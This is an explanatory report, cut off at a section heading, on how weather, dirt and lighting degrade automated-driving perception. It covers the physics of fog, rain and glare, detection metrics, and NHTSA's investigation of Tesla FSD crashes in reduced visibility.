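# Perception failures in automated driving under weather, dirt and changing light

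## How weather, dirt and light change what a vehicle's sensors record

Cars that steer or brake themselves depend on machine perception, which is software that uses camera images to estimate where the road runs and who else is on it. Many cars also have lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Fog, rain, dirt, darkness and low sun lower the quality of what these sensors record, even though the sensors still work. Engineers call this degradation. It can be severe, as when mud covers a lens, but it is often mild and builds up gradually, and the system can then miss a road user without any component reporting a fault.

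Suppose a car with automated steering and braking follows another into thin fog. Its software gives each object it detects a confidence score from 0 to 1 and acts on those above 0.5. In clear air, the lead car scores 0.9. As the fog thickens, the score falls to 0.7, then 0.55. When it reaches 0.45, the software drops the lead car from the list of objects it uses to plan its path. A human driver could still see the car ahead easily. The camera still delivers frames on time, no warning light comes on, and the car holds its speed.

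### From light to brakes

Light from the lead car passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens to an image sensor. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells (pixels), each of which converts the light it receives during one exposure into a number. A processor corrects brightness, colour and noise, then passes the picture to a neural network, a series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable constants. The network outputs boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a score. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold, links the rest from frame to frame, and sends them to a planner that computes a path and a speed. A controller converts the plan into steering and braking. Some recent systems combine most of these stages into one network that computes a path from the same pixels without producing an explicit list of objects.

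Engineers have to compromise on the detection threshold, because a low one makes the car brake for shadows and signs and a high one makes it miss faint objects. Tracking software usually retains an object for a few frames after its box disappears, which covers a brief gap in detection but not a lasting one. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres every second, and even on a dry road it needs roughly 50 metres to stop once it brakes hard.

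To train the network to produce these scores, engineers show it a large collection of images in which people have marked the objects, and an algorithm adjusts the network's constants until the output matches the marks. The result holds for images that resemble the collection. A difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. Fog causes one even where it hides nothing, because it changes the edges, colours and textures that the constants were fitted to. Foggy training images are scarce because, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, fog cannot be scheduled, and fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the streets when it comes.

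Researchers usually measure the loss in detection performance with average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct when its box overlaps the true box enough, often by at least half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall but generally reduces precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The mean AP over object classes is called mAP. AP is useful, but it covers all thresholds while a car on the road runs at one, and an average over thousands of objects barely changes when the detector misses a single distant pedestrian.

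Fog can make a detector miss more vehicles without making its reported detections less reliable. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) rendered 666 simulated driving scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. In the lightest fog, a detector trained on clear images lost about a fifth of its mAP, which fell from 0.692 to 0.561. Recall fell from 0.623 to 0.558, but precision did not fall (0.808 in clear air and 0.818 in the fog). Such an output gives downstream software no sign that vehicles are missing. Precision dropped markedly only in the densest fog, to 0.689, where recall was down to 0.253.

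### Who has to notice

Engineers design every driving system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, includes weather, time of day, geography and road type in these conditions. One of its examples is a cruise control for motorways "under fair weather conditions", which sets no numerical limit that a computer could check. The standard also says that weather can change quickly during a drive and that such a change need not count as leaving the ODD. At higher levels of automation, the system must determine when conditions call for a handover or a stop.

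The standard has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's order on crash reporting, groups Levels 1 and 2 as driver assistance. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed, a Level 2 feature does both, and the human driver must stay engaged throughout with either. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4, no human has to stand by while the car is in the conditions it was designed for. Driverless operation means nobody on board is driving or standing by to take over. According to SAE International, automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

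Up to Level 2, the driver monitors how well the system performs when its sensors' view is degraded, while from Level 3 the system monitors its own performance. Most of the market is staying at Level 2 or below. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 systems that until recently worked only in good weather and at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. It also reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series while carmakers expand supervised hands-free driving. The driver therefore remains the main safeguard when the sensors' view is degraded. US regulators have examined this reliance on the driver in their investigation of Tesla crashes in reduced visibility.

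### Fog and rain in the air

Fog does two things to a picture. Its droplets scatter light from the object out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. A short formula, which goes back to work by Koschmieder in 1924, covers both:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record there in clear air. d is the distance in metres to the object at that pixel. The extinction coefficient β is how much light the fog removes per metre, and the transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. The atmospheric light A is the brightness of fog too deep to see through. Near the car, t is close to 1 and the image looks normal, but as distance increases, t approaches 0 and the pixels approach the value A.

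The term A·(1 − t) is the same for two points on one car, such as a dark tyre and a bright bumper. It cancels when one point's brightness is subtracted from the other's, so the difference between them shrinks by exactly the factor t. The contrast of a dark object against the horizon sky also shrinks by the factor t. Visibility is the distance at which that contrast has fallen to 5 per cent. Setting exp(−β·d) to 0.05 gives d = ln 20 / β, or about 3/β. The 5 per cent threshold is a convention, though Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) found that it matched the visibility that weather observers report. Contrast thresholds vary widely between people, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Measurement of Visibility*, lists proposed values from below 1 per cent up to 20 per cent.

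At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. A car 50 metres ahead then keeps exp(−0.03 × 50) = exp(−1.5), or about 22 per cent of its contrast. A lidar pulse has to travel out and back, so its path through the fog is 100 metres, and exp(−3) leaves about 5 per cent of the echo. The loss comes on top of the ordinary weakening of any echo with distance. The same arithmetic for other densities, always with the car at 50 metres, gives:

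| Visibility | β (per metre) | Contrast left in the camera image | Lidar echo left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 78% | 61% |
| 300 m | 0.010 | 61% | 37% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% | 0.2% |

Contrast falls exponentially with distance, so the foreground is a poor guide to how much is lost farther away. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 10 metres ahead keeps 74 per cent of its contrast. The image degrades most at the distances where a vehicle must start braking from high speed.

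The formula assumes fog of even density and a single value of A for the whole scene. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that the assumption of a single value generally holds only by day. At night the light in the fog comes from street lamps and headlights, including the car's own, and it is brightest just in front of the bonnet. WMO also advises care in applying the relation between transmission and visibility to rain, snow or blowing sand. Smoke, dust and spray weaken and veil the view in broadly the same way as fog, but they come in clouds and plumes whose density changes from one metre to the next.

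Rain is made of fewer and larger drops than fog, and they fall quickly. *Single Image Deraining* and its successors treat each drop as a lens whose appearance depends mainly on refraction, the bending of light as it enters and leaves the water. During an exposure of 30 milliseconds, which *GTAV-NightRain* (2022) gives as typical, a large drop falling at 9 metres a second covers 27 centimetres and leaves a bright streak in the image. But few drops leave a visible streak of their own. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) calculated for one common research camera that only 1.24 per cent of drops cover a pixel or more in a downpour of 50 millimetres an hour, and 0.7 per cent in rain of 5 millimetres. The others merge into a faint veil.

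### Water and dirt on the glass

A drop on the windscreen or lens does far more harm than one in the air because it stays in place and covers more of the view. It also refracts light. *Model-based occlusion disentanglement for image-to-image translation* (2020) models the result as a small upside-down copy of the scene inside each drop, and the drop's appearance changes drastically with focus. A driving camera focuses on the distant road, so the drop is out of focus and its contents blur into their surroundings. According to earlier work reviewed in *M2GAN* (2021), objects seen through such a drop look larger and rounder, and their contours are hard to recognise. A continuous film of water or condensation bends light by slightly different amounts from place to place, so the image loses sharpness and local contrast but keeps the general layout of the scene. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) reproduces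 this effect with artificial blur.

Tyres throw mud or water onto the cameras, and wind deposits dust on them. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) states that dirt degrades the performance of cameras much more than that of other sensors. Surround-view cameras are the most exposed because they sit in the outer bodywork with no windscreen in front of them. Opaque dirt blocks light, while thin dirt scatters it and veils the image much as fog does, but equally at every distance.

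Soiling (dirt, water, ice or insects on a lens, windscreen or sensor cover) seldom looks like a spot in the picture. A lens collects light from each distant point across the whole width of its opening and focuses it on the sensor. A speck on the glass just in front blocks part of that light for a whole range of directions at once. If the opening is 3 millimetres wide and the speck 1 millimetre, the speck removes about a ninth of the light from a broad, soft-edged patch of the picture. Part of the view goes black only when a lump of mud is larger than the opening. At the distances found in a car, a camera usually cannot focus on both the glass and the scene beyond it. For *Raindrop Clarity* (2024), a collection of photographs taken through wet glass 5 to 25 centimetres from the camera, the photographers had to focus either on the drops or on the background.

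### Low sun and darkness

A camera pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can measure. It then returns its maximum value, and all differences in brightness above that level are lost. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, list the usual sources as the sun, oncoming headlights at night, and reflections from snow or ice. A strong light also affects other parts of the image. Some of it reflects between the lens surfaces and becomes stray light, which appears as bright discs or a general haze, and dust on the glass scatters still more. A film of dirt that has no visible effect under cloud can white out a large part of the image when the car turns towards a low sun.

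Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and the weakest light that a sensor can record in one exposure. When the sun is just above the road, the scene can exceed a camera's dynamic range because the sky is bright and the camera faces the shaded side of any vehicle ahead. A short exposure preserves the sky but loses the vehicle in noise, while a long exposure captures the vehicle but overexposes the sky. Many automotive sensors combine a long and a short exposure to extend the range, but this causes errors around anything that moves between the two.

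In the dark, camera images are noisier because each pixel collects fewer photons. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is 1 per cent at 10,000 photons but 10 per cent at 100, enough to hide a pedestrian in dark clothing whose brightness differs by a few per cent from that of the road behind. Electronic amplification brightens the picture but increases the noise by the same factor.

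In dim light, a camera can collect light for longer, but motion then smears the image. Suppose a car turns at a junction at 20 degrees a second, and its camera has a 100-degree view across 1,280 pixels. During a 30-millisecond exposure, the view shifts by 0.6 degrees. That is between five and six pixels at the centre of the image, about the width of a pedestrian 50 metres away. On a straight road the smear is smaller, but it grows towards the edges of the image, where a person stepping off the pavement first appears.

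### What exposure control and image processing can do

A camera's output is processed before it reaches the network. An automatic control sets exposure and amplification from the brightness of recent frames, so its settings lag by some frames when the light changes suddenly, as at the mouth of a tunnel. Further steps suppress noise, reconstruct colour, and compress a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of values that the network accepts, commonly 256 per colour. Each step can also remove useful information. Noise suppression, for instance, smooths out faint texture along with the noise.

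If the lead car is 50 metres away and differs from its background by 100 brightness steps in clear air, it differs by about 22 steps in the fog of the worked example, and by 5 when visibility drops to 50 metres. (This assumes that steps are proportional to light, which is only approximately true of real cameras.) Contrast stretching can multiply the 5 steps back up to 100, but it also multiplies the noise by 20 and cannot restore detail that was finer than one step.

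Panwar and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison of two ways fog harms detection: it destroys information, and it makes images unlike those the detector was trained on (distribution shift). They first ran three fog-removal programs on images before passing them to a detector trained in clear air. The best program recovered between a third and a half of the lost mAP. They then trained a separate detector on foggy images at each density. These detectors scored 0.693 in light fog, 0.716 in moderate fog (100 metres' visibility) and 0.647 in dense fog, against 0.692 for the clear-trained detector in clear air. Panwar and colleagues attribute the limit on the fog-removal programs to information that fog has destroyed. That can hardly be the main reason in light and moderate fog, because the fog-trained detectors worked from the same pixels and still matched or exceeded the clear-air score.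 Most of the loss at those two densities therefore came from distribution shift.

The result probably overstates how well detection would work with real cameras in fog. The fog formula adds no sensor noise, which would hide some of the faint contrast. The marked objects are all four-wheeled vehicles, and on the road nobody can choose the detector that matches the day's fog. The result still shows that an image can contain enough evidence for one network to detect a vehicle that another network of the same design misses.

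### Lidar and radar in the same conditions

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. Fog weakens the light on its way to a solid object and back, as in the table above, and the droplets also return an echo of their own. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) shows the received signal with two peaks, one from the target and one from the fog. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) used this optical model to add fog to clear-weather recordings. In *Robo3D*'s version (2023), the software compares the two echoes for every measured point. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays where it was and only its intensity drops. If the fog's echo is stronger, the software moves the point to a false position in the air. Mohamed and Huang note that lidar in fog can produce objects that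 do not exist and distort the shape and position of those that do. In the simulated dense fog of *FogDrive*, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

Radar avoids most of these effects because of its long wavelength. Car radar at 77 gigahertz uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while Panwar and colleagues report fog droplets of 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, at least a hundred times smaller. Waves pass such small obstacles almost undisturbed. Laser light has a wavelength of about one thousandth of a millimetre, close to the size of the droplets, so it scatters strongly. Raindrops measure a millimetre or more, so heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does, and wet snow packed over the sensor cover can block it. Radar also gives a much coarser picture than a camera and little information about what kind of object reflected the wave. Physics determines only the raw signal,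 not a network's output, so each sensor's performance in real weather has to be measured.

### What a car can clear, and what counts as subtle

The car can reverse some degradation itself. Wipers clear the part of the windscreen they sweep, which usually includes the area in front of the forward camera, and heating removes mist and ice. For exposed cameras, *SoildNet* (2019) describes nozzles that spray warm water from a separate tank, which the owner has to refill. Headlights restore light within their reach, and exposure control handles slow changes in brightness. According to *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), the main difference between a soiled lens and bad weather is that a cleaning system can fix the soiled lens. However, an automatic spray starts only if software has recognised the dirt. *SoilingNet* (2019) adds that dirt often covers only part of the image, so the perception software may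 still work properly on the rest.

A car cannot clear fog, smoke, dust or falling snow from the air. Headlights can make it harder to see in fog, because the droplets reflect the light back. Detail lost in saturated pixels cannot be recovered, and beyond the range of the headlights, processing can reduce photon noise only by losing detail. A scratched or aged lens stays that way until someone replaces it. In these cases the car can slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over to the driver, but to do any of these it must measure how poor the view has become.

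Degradation can be subtle in two ways. In the first, a person can still make out the scene. The lead car at 50 metres in the worked example keeps 22 per cent of its contrast, more than four times the 5 per cent at which meteorologists consider a dark object just recognisable. A supervising driver therefore sees the car plainly and has no reason to suspect that the software does not detect it. In the second, the change is too slow or too slight to trigger a fault code, which a car's electronics store when a component stops responding or returns values outside its limits. When a dust film builds up over three weeks, the images remain valid every day, and a check that compares each frame with the last finds no difference.

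SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the automation from performing reliably. The definition expressly excludes brief lapses in Level 1 and Level 2 features that result from inherent design limitations. A driver-assistance feature that stops detecting the car ahead for a few seconds in thin fog therefore does not count as a system failure.

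## Crashes and incidents in reduced visibility

NHTSA is investigating a possible safety defect in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 feature that senses the road with cameras alone. FSD allegedly fails to detect when its cameras' view is too poor, or detects it too late to warn the driver. A regulator can treat such a lapse as a possible safety defect even though SAE International does not count it as a system failure.

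### Four crashes, then nine

NHTSA's defects office opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after finding four cases in the crash reports that manufacturers must file. In each case, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged and then crashed. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash led to a reported injury. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars with the feature, whether or not they had had a problem.

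On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Just Auto, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall. The upgrade does not establish a defect, and the analysis can end without a recall. NHTSA closed the first stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and began the second with its opening summary for EA26002 (2026). The count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA learned of seven from mandatory reports or the press, two from Tesla and none from owners' complaints. The estimated number of cars had grown to 3,203,754, and the model years now extended to 2026.

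NHTSA also changed its description of the problem. In 2024 it described engineering controls that failed to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. Since March 2026 the alleged defect has been a failure to detect that the car's view is degraded and to warn the driver. Under the newer wording, NHTSA has to establish whether the car detected its poor view and whether it warned the driver in time to act, because a collision in fog is not enough to show a defect.

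In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by March, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD again either did not detect the conditions or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many additional crashes there were, and it does not say that all nine crashes involved a lost or undetected lead vehicle.

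This resembles the worked example in thin fog, where the lead car drops out of the software's list and the driver gets no sign of it. The comparison is limited because NHTSA published no images, confidence scores, speeds or measured visibilities. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether glare or dust had hidden the vehicle from the camera or whether the network failed to find a vehicle that was still visible in the image. Better training could help if the vehicle was visible, but if it was hidden, the system needs another sensor, a lower speed or a handover.

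### An update after the fatal crash

Tesla introduced degradation detection, which detects when a system's sensor visibility is too poor, when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved version of degradation detection the next day. The sequence suggests that the crash prompted the work, though NHTSA does not state this.

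Tesla then analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update may have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla, which designed the update, did not claim that it would have prevented those three crashes, and NHTSA reports no comparable benefit for the other six. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the update would have made a difference in only three crashes, which is firmer than Tesla's statement about both the three and the other six. NHTSA has said it is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", but in March it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

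The count of nine may be too low. Tesla described limitations in its internal data and labelling that kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The agency had already begun to examine late crash reports from Tesla in a separate audit. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. The engineering analysis will also cover six more recent incidents, but NHTSA calls them "potentially related", so adding them to the nine would be premature.

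### What the regulator has asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. The requests show what the investigators want to know and are not findings. In a few places the letter also describes material that Tesla had already submitted.

In the letter, reduced visibility means circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne obscurants or light sources. According to a footnote, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may clear darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. Ordinary night driving and ordinary rain are therefore largely outside the investigation. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, even if the driver took over before impact.

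Most of the press attention has gone to a paper titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the first stage. NHTSA considers it relevant to design changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. It now wants the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind the paper, and an explanation of how the paper relates to any design change. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the letter does not reproduce the text, so it is unclear which situations and software version this applied to, or whether the company accepted the argument.

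In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA presents the change as fact in Request 14 and asks for the reasons, the metrics and any study of its effect on drivers. Electrek (2026) describes it as softening a warning that tells drivers the system cannot see. That is a fair description, but the motive is unknown. Designers sometimes tone down frequent alerts because drivers learn to ignore a chime that usually precedes nothing. However, a driver who is watching the road may not notice a silent yellow message.

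The letter also names two Tesla programs, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, NHTSA asks how many images Tesla used for training and testing, how many of them showed fog, glare or airborne dust, how often the software was right or wrong, and what its cut-off is. These questions are consistent with the programs being trained classifiers. If they are, the software meant to detect degradation was itself trained on example images and may perform worse in conditions that few of those images show. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla changed the cut-off when it introduced another update, "direct photon count".

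On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla presented direct photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Elon Musk said the network uses raw counts from the image sensor, without the usual processing that produces a viewable picture. This can help in glare because raw values often come in 4,096 steps or more, against 256 in a processed image, so they can preserve faint differences near a bright sun that processing would remove. Raw counts cannot restore saturated pixels or the contrast lost to fog and dust, although the finer steps would preserve a little more of the contrast that remains. The update could therefore work as Tesla claims in glare and still do little in dense fog. NHTSA has asked which cars have it and whether it would have improved detection in each of the nine crashes.

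Two further requests would supply the figures that the public summaries lack. In request 7, NHTSA divides the approach to a patch of poor visibility into intervals:

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from first detection until the driver receives an alert;
- from the alert until disengagement.

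Tesla must also describe the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. Under Request 8, it must give the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. From these distances, an engineer could work out the speed above which a car in fog cannot stop before hitting an object it has detected.

### Tesla's public position and the state of the case

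Tesla holds that the driver must supervise FSD at all times, and a footnote on its website states that the feature does "not make the vehicle autonomous". Its promotional statements go further, and NHTSA quotes fifteen of them, asking whether each matches what the system was designed to do and what it has demonstrated. Musk replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a video that, according to its poster, showed FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's own account claimed that the feature "can drive in whiteout conditions". These posts are relevant to a case about warnings because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

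Jalopnik quotes Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. That claim has to be settled with measurements in real weather. According to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, Musk has conceded that the system has difficulty detecting small, dark animals on grey asphalt at night. Tesla advertises that FSD version 15 adapts better to bad weather and improves the rate of safety-critical interventions 25-fold. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that the company has not disclosed how it calculated that figure.

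Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, the company asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The new deadline of 23 September covers "Radar Saves Us", the crash-by-crash data, the list of design changes, Tesla's internal tests and the history of its driver alerts, among others. The remaining requests were still due on 12 August, including those on the reasons for the yellow alert, the training data of the failsafe software and the conditions that the system cannot recognise. By mid-October 2026, no answers had appeared in public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, still treats the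 analysis as open.

### A bright sky, dark motorways and a foggy street

The best-known earlier case is the crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an older and simpler driver-assistance feature, drove under a semitrailer that was turning left across its path, and the driver died. Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Because of that statement, the crash became a standard example of lighting conditions causing a camera to miss an obstacle.

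The official findings give much less support to poor contrast as an explanation for the Williston crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its 2017 report that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. It named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods. NHTSA, which closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend, also treated crossing traffic as outside the expected capabilities of automatic braking at the time. The car also had radar, which a bright sky does not affect. Poor contrast may have played a part, but the car might well have hit the trailer under a grey sky too.

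Two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise are more closely linked to lighting. BlueCruise is a Level 2 feature that uses a camera and radar to allow hands-free driving on approved motorways. In San Antonio in February 2024 and in Philadelphia a week later, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with BlueCruise active hit stationary vehicles on the motorway at night. Three people died. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in January 2025, it wrote that BlueCruise has limitations in detecting stationary vehicles and that poor lighting may limit the system's performance.

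NHTSA also described a design choice unrelated to darkness. At 62 mph (100 km/h) and above, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to reports of stationary objects, because false reports at long range could cause needless hard braking. The software could therefore ignore a stationary car that the sensors had detected. NHTSA connected the crashes to perception in general terms, and its account does not establish how much darkness contributed to them.

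Darkness at the time of a crash is weak evidence of a perception failure on its own. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes, initially 11, in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles at scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because, according to Digital Trends, their controls did too little to prevent misuse by drivers. The same article describes a crash in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure shortly before midnight and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at impact or established that any visual limitation played a role. Another driver reported that FSD did not slow for a moving train at a level crossing in fog. The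 fog fits the NHTSA investigation, but the account comes from the driver.

Before dawn one day in April 2023, five Waymo robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, stopped in a residential street in San Francisco and blocked traffic. Waymo attributed the stops to dense fog and said it planned software updates to improve how its cars handle fog. The cars, which have lidar and radar as well as cameras, had apparently detected that the conditions exceeded their limits. Nobody was hurt. The public accounts come from the local press and Waymo, and there was no official investigation of what the sensors recorded.

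Regulators expect robotaxis to recognise when conditions are too bad to drive in. When California's utilities commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in 2022, it excluded rides in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. A company can keep its cars in the depot when the forecast is bad, but a car that meets a fog bank halfway through a trip still has to recognise it and find a safe place to stop. Flooded roads pose a different problem, because a camera may show the water clearly but not how deep it is.

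### Braking for something that is not there

Automated driving systems can also brake for objects that do not exist. NHTSA opened an inquiry into this kind of braking in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The inquiry covered about 416,000 cars. Owners reported that, with driver assistance on, their cars braked sharply at motorway speed without warning, often several times in one drive.

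Tesla removed radar during these model years, which suggests a possible explanation for the braking. But NHTSA's opening summary provides no evidence that poor visibility makes cars brake when nothing is in the way. It described the braking as random and did not mention fog, glare, dust or any other visibility condition. Braking caused by a shadow, a mirage or low sun could seem random to a driver, but so could braking caused by a software error in perfect light.

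In request 16 of its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections, and the braking they cause, in reduced visibility. It also asks how each change affected the rate of missed detections. A manufacturer that raises the detection threshold after complaints about needless braking will also miss more real vehicles in fog. Tesla had until 23 September to say whether it had made such a trade-off.

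### What crash statistics can and cannot add

Case files cannot show whether automated cars crash more often in poor light than human drivers do. The study most often cited on this question is Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They collected about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes with similar circumstances across the two groups and compared how often particular conditions occurred in each. For vehicles with automated driving systems, as distinct from driver assistance, the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times those for human-driven vehicles, and the odds of a crash during a turn were 1.98 times as high. In most other situations, the comparison favoured automation.

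The study's design limits what the odds ratio of 5.25 can show, because it compares only vehicles that crashed and has no data on miles driven without a crash. Suppose that 2 of every 100 human crashes happen at dawn or dusk, and that an automated fleet on the same roads at the same hours prevents four-fifths of the crashes at other times but none of those at dawn or dusk. The odds that one of the fleet's crashes happened at dawn or dusk are then five times the human odds, although the fleet is as safe as human drivers at those hours and much safer the rest of the time. A fleet that does more of its driving at dawn and dusk would also produce a high ratio.

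There are other reasons to treat the study's result with caution. Companies that run automated vehicles must report even minor crashes, while many minor crashes between human drivers are never recorded in a database. Twilight is short, so a small number of crashes can strongly affect the result. Many of the early reports on automated vehicles also came from test fleets with a safety driver on board, and such cars usually have lidar, which supplies its own light. A crash at dusk may therefore have more to do with traffic, other drivers' eyesight or the hours of testing than with a camera. The study gives a reason to examine low light closely, but it does not measure perception failures.

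Newer fleet data account for miles driven but leave out the weather. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo cars with no human at the wheel had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries per mile than their benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo employs the researchers, although the crash reports they used are public. They divided the results by type of crash, such as collisions with pedestrians or at junctions, but gave no separate rate for fog, glare or dusk. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly in rare conditions. If it drove one mile in a thousand in fog, crashing there at ten times its usual rate would raise its overall rate by less than one per cent.

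The figures for human drivers are incomplete in the same way. The US Federal Highway Administration reports a long-run average of more than 38,700 crashes and over 600 deaths a year in fog. People plainly do badly in fog too, but these totals do not account for how many miles they drove in it, how dense it was, or how many drivers slowed down or stayed at home.

The nine Tesla crashes are hard to interpret as a rate without knowing how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust over the same period. If it drove one million, the rate is nine crashes per million miles. If it drove 100 million, the rate is about one crash per 11 million miles. In request 2, NHTSA asks Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage since July 2024, separately for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. That would give a total for each mode but no breakdown by visibility. A fair comparison between FSD and human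 drivers would need the miles FSD drove in fog of a known density, the miles people drove in the same cars through the same fog, and crashes counted by the same rule for both.

Public crash reports are unlikely to fill the gap because they often omit the details an outsider would need. After a Model X left the road in Naples, Florida, on 30 September 2026 and a passenger died, Tesla confirmed to NHTSA that Autopilot or FSD had been active. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* says that Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road met the system's operating conditions as confidential business information. The report left the cause open, and without those details a reader cannot tell whether visibility played a part.

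## Tests of production cars in rain, fog, darkness and dirt

On a test track, engineers can drive the same car towards the same obstacle in good and bad conditions, a comparison that crash records do not provide. They test the whole car, including its wipers, camera and brakes, and need no access to the manufacturer's software. The best-documented tests come from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. AAA put water and dirt on windscreens in daylight, while IIHS studied pedestrian detection at night. Neither covered fog, airborne dust or low sun, the conditions at issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation.

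### Water on the windscreen

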